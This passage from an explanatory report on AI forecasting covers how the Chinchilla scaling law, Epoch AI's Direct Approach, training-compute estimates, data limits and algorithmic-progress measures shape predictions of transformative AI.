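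The ten-year shift also depends on how slowly compute grows in the notebook's later decades. If a hundredfold reduction moves the date by ten years, compute must be growing only about 1.6-fold a year. The same correction would move the date by about two years if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, the recent rate in Epoch AI's data.

### Why the published date moved

In May 2023, Epoch AI released an interactive model that converts the compute requirement into a date. The model projects spending, hardware and algorithmic progress, and its date for transformative AI is when effective compute first exceeds the requirement. The published median is now seven years earlier than it was at launch. The first row below comes from Epoch AI's code repository, *timelines-direct-approach*, and matches the median at launch. The second comes from Convergence Analysis.

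| Version | 10% chance by | Median | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early output | 2026 | 2036 | 79% |
| Account from May 2024 | 2025 | 2033 | 79% |
| Current page | 2025 | 2029 | 91% |

None of this movement came from a new scaling law. Epoch AI's changelog does not list one, and the page still uses Hoffmann's fit, although Convergence Analysis reported that Epoch AI intended to adopt the refit.

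The log does record large changes to the other inputs. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its 80% range for annual growth in training spending from 34–91% to 146–246%. The old range was based on only the largest training runs, while the new one is based on all the notable runs in Epoch AI's dataset. Epoch AI also raised the range for algorithmic progress slightly, from 0.21–0.65 to about 0.24–0.78 orders of magnitude a year.

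Three months earlier, Epoch AI had also begun to allow for the requirement being an upper bound. It moved the whole distribution closer to 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying each value's distance from 10^25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. This adjustment lowers a requirement of 10^32 FLOP to 10^30.

It's hard to match each median to a particular change. Epoch AI switched off the interactive version in March 2024, so the 2033 figure in the May account probably comes from an earlier version of the model. The page has had no logged update since then.

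The page gives the size coefficient as 306, but Hoffmann's paper gives 406.4. This is probably a misprint, because Convergence Analysis lists 406 for the notebook, with the same standard deviation of 25 that the page gives. If the model did use 306, the requirement in the worked example would fall by a little more than half. The standard deviation of 0.05 that Epoch AI assigns to the data exponent matters far more, because varying the exponent by that much in either direction gives requirements from about 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^34 FLOP.

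Convergence Analysis tested the interactive model's sensitivity to the two judgemental inputs, starting from the 2033 median:

| Change | Median date |
|---|---|
| Slowdown range cut from 6.6–433 to 5–100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown range cut to 2–5 | 2076 |
| Required k ten times longer | 2057 |

Assuming sharper judges pushes the date back because they are harder to fool. Changes that moved the date earlier had much less effect, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. The model assumes that a run of 10^25 FLOP was not enough, which limits how early the date can be.

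### The model with a forecasting tournament's inputs

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the model with predictions from a 2022 tournament. The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and 89 were experts, many of them in AI or catastrophic risk. Hadshar kept Epoch AI's compute requirement and replaced three other inputs:

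| | Epoch AI's early inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Annual growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Resulting median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

The ranges are not exactly comparable, because Epoch AI's cover 80% of its distribution, while the tournament's run from the median 5th-percentile forecast to the median 95th-percentile forecast. Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

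Some of the tournament's forecasters had cited the Chinchilla law as a reason to expect slower spending. One team expected models with more than about 100 billion parameters to run short of training data, and concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Another thought the law was discouraging researchers from adding parameters. The law therefore affected the forecast's budget as well as its compute requirement, and its effect on the budget made the predicted date later.

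The superforecasters' estimates of spending and algorithmic progress now look too low. Their median for the largest run of 2024 was $35 million, well below Epoch AI's estimate of about $60 million for 2023. Epoch AI later estimated algorithmic progress at a threefold gain each year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. That is more than twice the top of either group's range, although the tournament had asked specifically about image classifiers.

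When run on the participants' inputs, the model gives much higher odds of transformative AI by 2070 than the participants themselves gave. With the superforecasters' inputs it gives 53%, but their median answer was 3.75% when Hadshar's colleagues asked them directly. For experts, the figures are 65% and 16%. The survey defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Many participants evidently doubted that enough compute and a model able to pass as a scientist would produce such growth.

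### Predicting benchmark scores

Other forecasters avoided the question of what a human-like loss would be by predicting scores on existing tests. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used results from the GPT-3 paper for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden rescaled each benchmark score so that zero meant guessing and one meant the best achievable score, plotted the scores against the models' loss, and extended the trends to larger models. Scores on most benchmarks improved smoothly and at similar rates as loss fell, but arithmetic was one of the exceptions.

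In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden checked the trends against PaLM's scores. The Chinchilla law then raised the question of how much compute the predicted scores would require. A commenter on the post overlaid the graphs of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws and estimated that performance requiring 10^27 FLOP under the Kaplan law would require 10^25 under the Chinchilla law.

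Hoffmann's equation supports the estimate. If a developer scaled up from GPT-3 with Kaplan's exponents, a run of 10^27 FLOP would reach the same loss as a compute-optimal run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This saving is far larger than the roughly fourfold one for PaLM, because models that follow Kaplan's split become increasingly short of data as they grow.

Finnveden was at first unsure how to convert the forecasts, because the two laws came from different datasets and the same loss could correspond to different abilities. Also, only Hoffmann's equation included a minimum loss. In 2023 Finnveden converted the graphs to Chinchilla scaling and added PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

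David Owen tested this kind of forecast more systematically in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2024). Owen fitted scaling laws to older models' benchmark scores, then compared the predictions with newer models' scores. Predictions from compute were moderately accurate for average scores across many tasks. They were less accurate for individual tasks, though still better than chance or than assuming each task's past average. Forecasters could therefore use compute to predict broad progress, but had much less basis for predicting when models would acquire a particular skill.

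By 2026 forecasters mostly measured capability directly instead of inferring it from loss. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 it changed the index's statistical method to estimate uncertainty better. Another common measure is the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully about half the time.

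Forecasters also pay more attention to the effect of AI on AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when coding will be fully automated. Improvements since the model's April 2025 version moved the median date by roughly three to five years, mostly because the new version better models how AI speeds up AI research. Neither the Chinchilla law nor the Direct Approach includes this effect.

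## Estimating training runs, data needs and efficiency gains

Compute-based forecasts start from the compute used to train earlier models, which developers seldom publish. Epoch AI estimates it for a database of over 3,700 models. Analysts can use the Chinchilla law to fill in missing figures, and in 2022 forecasters also used it to predict the future sizes of models and datasets.

### Reconstructing a training run

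Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods for estimating training compute. If a developer has disclosed a model's size and data, Epoch AI counts operations with the 6ND rule and multiplies by the number of passes through the data. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N includes only the active parameters. If the developer has disclosed the hardware instead, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Utilisation is typically 30–50% in large runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because it often has to guess the utilisation.

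Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, giving an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, the training run used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. At a peak of about 10^15 operations a second each, those chips could have performed 1.0 × 10^26 operations in that time. The estimate therefore implies a utilisation of 38%, which is within the usual range.

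For some models neither method works, so Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

An analyst who knows a model's size but not its data can also assume Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained each of the Llama 3 models below on about 15 trillion tokens, which shows how badly the assumption can fail:

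| Model | Tokens per parameter | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Estimate at 20 tokens per parameter | Underestimated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 210 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.9 |

The error depends on which figure the analyst has. Someone who knew only that the 70B model was trained on 15 trillion tokens would infer 750 billion parameters and overestimate the compute elevenfold. If they knew only the compute, they would infer about 230 billion parameters, roughly three times the actual number.

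### The largest known runs

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla's.

Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If training compute grew fivefold a year from that level, it would reach nearly 8 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, about 15 times Grok 4's total. Developers may well have done larger runs than Grok 4's without disclosing enough for an estimate. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

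The fivefold rate also describes the largest runs, which haven't always produced the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

Longer training runs account for about a third of past growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that training time has risen 1.4-fold a year, and expects it to reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that don't make economic sense, so compute would then grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

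### What forecasters expected in 2022

Nardo examined 45 language models from 2018 to 2022 whose size and training data were known. The table compares their average growth with what would have been optimal under each law for the same growth in compute.

| | Parameters, growth per year | Tokens, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trend | 3.0-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Kaplan law | 4.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
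| Chinchilla law | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold |

Developers had been scaling their models somewhere between what the two laws recommended. Nardo expected them to adopt Chinchilla's, and asked what would happen if only 3.2 trillion tokens were available. Developers would use them up in May 2025 on the old trend and in December 2023 on the Chinchilla trend. After that, all additional compute would have to go into larger models.

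The limit was far too low. Llama 3, released in April 2024, used nearly five times as many tokens as the limit allowed. Without the limit, Nardo's Chinchilla trend gives 4.4 trillion tokens for that month and the old trend gives 1.3 trillion, so token use did grow faster than the old trend. Both trends describe an average model, and a leading model should lie above them, as Chinchilla did by a factor of about 2.5. The Chinchilla trend reaches 15 trillion tokens by mid-2025. Two Chinese models of that time, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, used about that many, according to a comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*.

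The blogger nostalgebraist popularised the worry about data in *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022). Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the post relied on Hoffmann's faulty fit. That fit gives PaLM a size penalty of 0.04 and a data penalty of 0.19, so making PaLM larger without more text would have helped very little. The 2024 refit lowers the data penalty to 0.09. Data was still the bigger constraint in 2022, but by a factor of about two instead of nearly five. Developers had not run out of data, since Llama 3 used about 20 times as much as PaLM.

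Some early readers of Hoffmann's paper expected language models not to get any larger for at least a few years. Under its scaling law, a model of 520 billion parameters made sense only with 60 times Gopher's compute, and a model of one trillion parameters needed about 200 times as much as Gopher. Epoch AI counts Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 200 times Gopher's compute.

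This expectation concerned dense models, which use all their parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released in 2024, was still smaller than PaLM. GPT-4 appeared within a year with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, but it reportedly uses only a fraction of them for each token, so it doesn't contradict the expectation.

Total parameter counts also fell after GPT-4. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, inferred sizes from how fast companies served their models and what they charged. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion.

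### Why developers train past the optimum

The Chinchilla law minimises only training compute, but a model with N parameters also needs about 2N operations for every token it processes in use. Erdil argues that the surge of customers brought by ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave developers good reason to train smaller models for longer.

According to the 2024 refit, Llama 3 70B should have the same loss as a compute-optimal model with about 186 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The larger model would take 42% less compute to train but 2.7 times as much to run. Meta's choice of a smaller model trained on more data therefore saves compute overall once the model has processed about 11 trillion tokens in use, which is fewer than it was trained on. This estimate is rough, because Hoffmann's type of equation is least accurate so far from the usual ratio of training tokens to parameters.

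Developers could also improve small models through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, for example on text the large one has written. The extra cost of running a larger model also grew when models began to reason at length before answering, since a model may write ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees.

A high ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't always mean a model is overtrained. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so only a small share of the parameters is active at a time. Nesov estimates that a model with one in 30 parameters active uses compute about six times as efficiently as a dense one, but also needs six times as many tokens per active parameter. Starting from Llama 3.1's dense ratio of about 40, the optimal ratio would be about 240, twelve times Hoffmann's 20. DeepSeek-R1-0528 has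 about 400 tokens per active parameter, so it is overtrained less than twofold by Nesov's estimate, compared with twentyfold by Hoffmann's ratio.

Nesov assumes that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fairly steady as compute grows. A commenter disagreed and thought the ratio should rise, which would make data run short sooner. The commenter recommended Farseer, a newer scaling law proposed as an alternative to Chinchilla's. In the experiments behind Farseer, Chinchilla's type of equation made systematic errors at both ends of the range.

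Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Growth seems to have resumed later than that. OpenAI built GPT-5, released in August 2025, on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Nesov estimates that by 2026 the largest models had about ten trillion total parameters.

### How much data is left

If developers keep a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the amount of data they have limits how much compute they can use for a training run. With D tokens and r tokens per parameter, the largest run is 6D²/r FLOP. Doubling the data therefore allows four times the compute.

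Epoch AI researchers predicted in 2022 that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. They later raised their estimate of the stock to about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 added images, video and repeated use of the same data. Its estimate was 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. For the high end, Epoch AI starts with two quadrillion tokens of text and four quadrillion of images and video, doubles the total for growth by 2030, discards 80% as poor quality and assumes developers can train on the rest ten times. On its central estimates, power and chips would limit training first, at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

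These limits depend heavily on the Chinchilla ratio. At 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. At Nesov's ratio of 240, they are enough for 4 × 10^27, only three times Nesov's guess for Mythos 5. Part of this reduction in compute does no harm, because a sparse model also does more with each operation.

When data runs short, developers can repeat it or build a larger model than the ratio recommends. Nesov assumes they will split the shortfall evenly between the two. The forecast for 2031 is a run of 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP with a fifteenth of the ideal amount of data. Developers would train on all of it about four times, using a model about four times larger than they would choose with unlimited text. Nardo predicted this shift to larger models for 2023, and Nesov expects it to begin in 2027.

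Epoch AI excluded AI-generated data from its limits because the evidence was mixed. Such data works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated that generating a full training set with AI would roughly double the cost of a run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the growth in scale still appears likely to continue through 2030.

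### A one-time gain in efficiency

Researchers count the switch from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's as algorithmic progress because it lowers the compute needed for a given loss without new hardware. They measure this progress as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to reach the same loss as the new one.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a fourfold saving in compute, like the one available for PaLM, equals 16 months of progress, or about an eighth of the period studied.

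In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated the gain directly by taking Hoffmann's law as correct and calculating how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's. The gain stays below tenfold over much of the range that developers use. Measured in orders of magnitude, 72% of the progress they could trace came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, and most of the rest came from the new scaling law. The scaling law's share is therefore up to about a quarter, compared with an eighth when calculated from Ho's rate. The share is larger partly because Gundlach's team included only innovations whose effects it could estimate, which made the total smaller.

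Both figures probably overstate what developers gained in practice. Gundlach's calculation assumes they followed Kaplan's law before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards. The models in Nardo's dataset were already partway between the two, so there was less waste to remove. Developers who overtrain have since given up some of the saving to get models that are cheaper to run, and Llama 3 70B used about 1.7 times the compute that compute-optimal training would have required.

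A developer can correct a bad split of compute between parameters and data only once. A forecaster who treated a fourfold gain in 2022 as a yearly rate would project a roughly 1,000-fold increase in effective compute over five years, when the correction gives a factor of four in total. The calculated gain keeps growing with scale, but only relative to a developer who still follows Kaplan's scaling law. Erdil makes the same point about model size, calling the switch a "one-time effect" that gives no reason to expect models to keep shrinking.

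Ho's average rate includes many such jumps, so extending it assumes that new ones will keep arriving. Other estimates are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the compute needed to match earlier models falls by a factor of up to 60 each year. Readers questioned how much this result depends on xAI's Grok models, because many of their closed competitors lack good compute estimates.

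### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

Hoffmann's law covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then post-train the model, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Until 2024, most language models took about 100 times more compute to pre-train than to post-train. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models, introduced around September 2024, cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold, a bigger saving than PaLM could have made by following the Chinchilla law.

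OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it at coding and search. By one estimate, developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. Epoch AI expected that pace to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon take up much of the budget.

The best available measure of the effect of reasoning is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If reasoning accounts for the whole gap, more than half of recent progress depends on methods the Chinchilla law does not cover. The comparison probably exaggerates that share, because developers moved their best researchers and largest budgets to reasoning models.

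The gains from reinforcement learning are hard to separate from the gains from the extra compute that models spend on each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. He estimates from OpenAI's published charts for its o1 model that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning gives the same benefit as 100 times more compute at answering time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of the argument but doubts the number, which rests on a few points from charts with unlabelled axes. Better algorithms have also more than doubled the improvement from the same increase in training.

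Longer answers are expensive at first, but the cost falls quickly. To score about 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

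Reinforcement learning also makes the compute used in training runs harder to estimate. Models spend much of this training writing out attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes chip utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. An analyst who applies the usual 30–50% to the chip time of a modern run could overstate its compute by several times.
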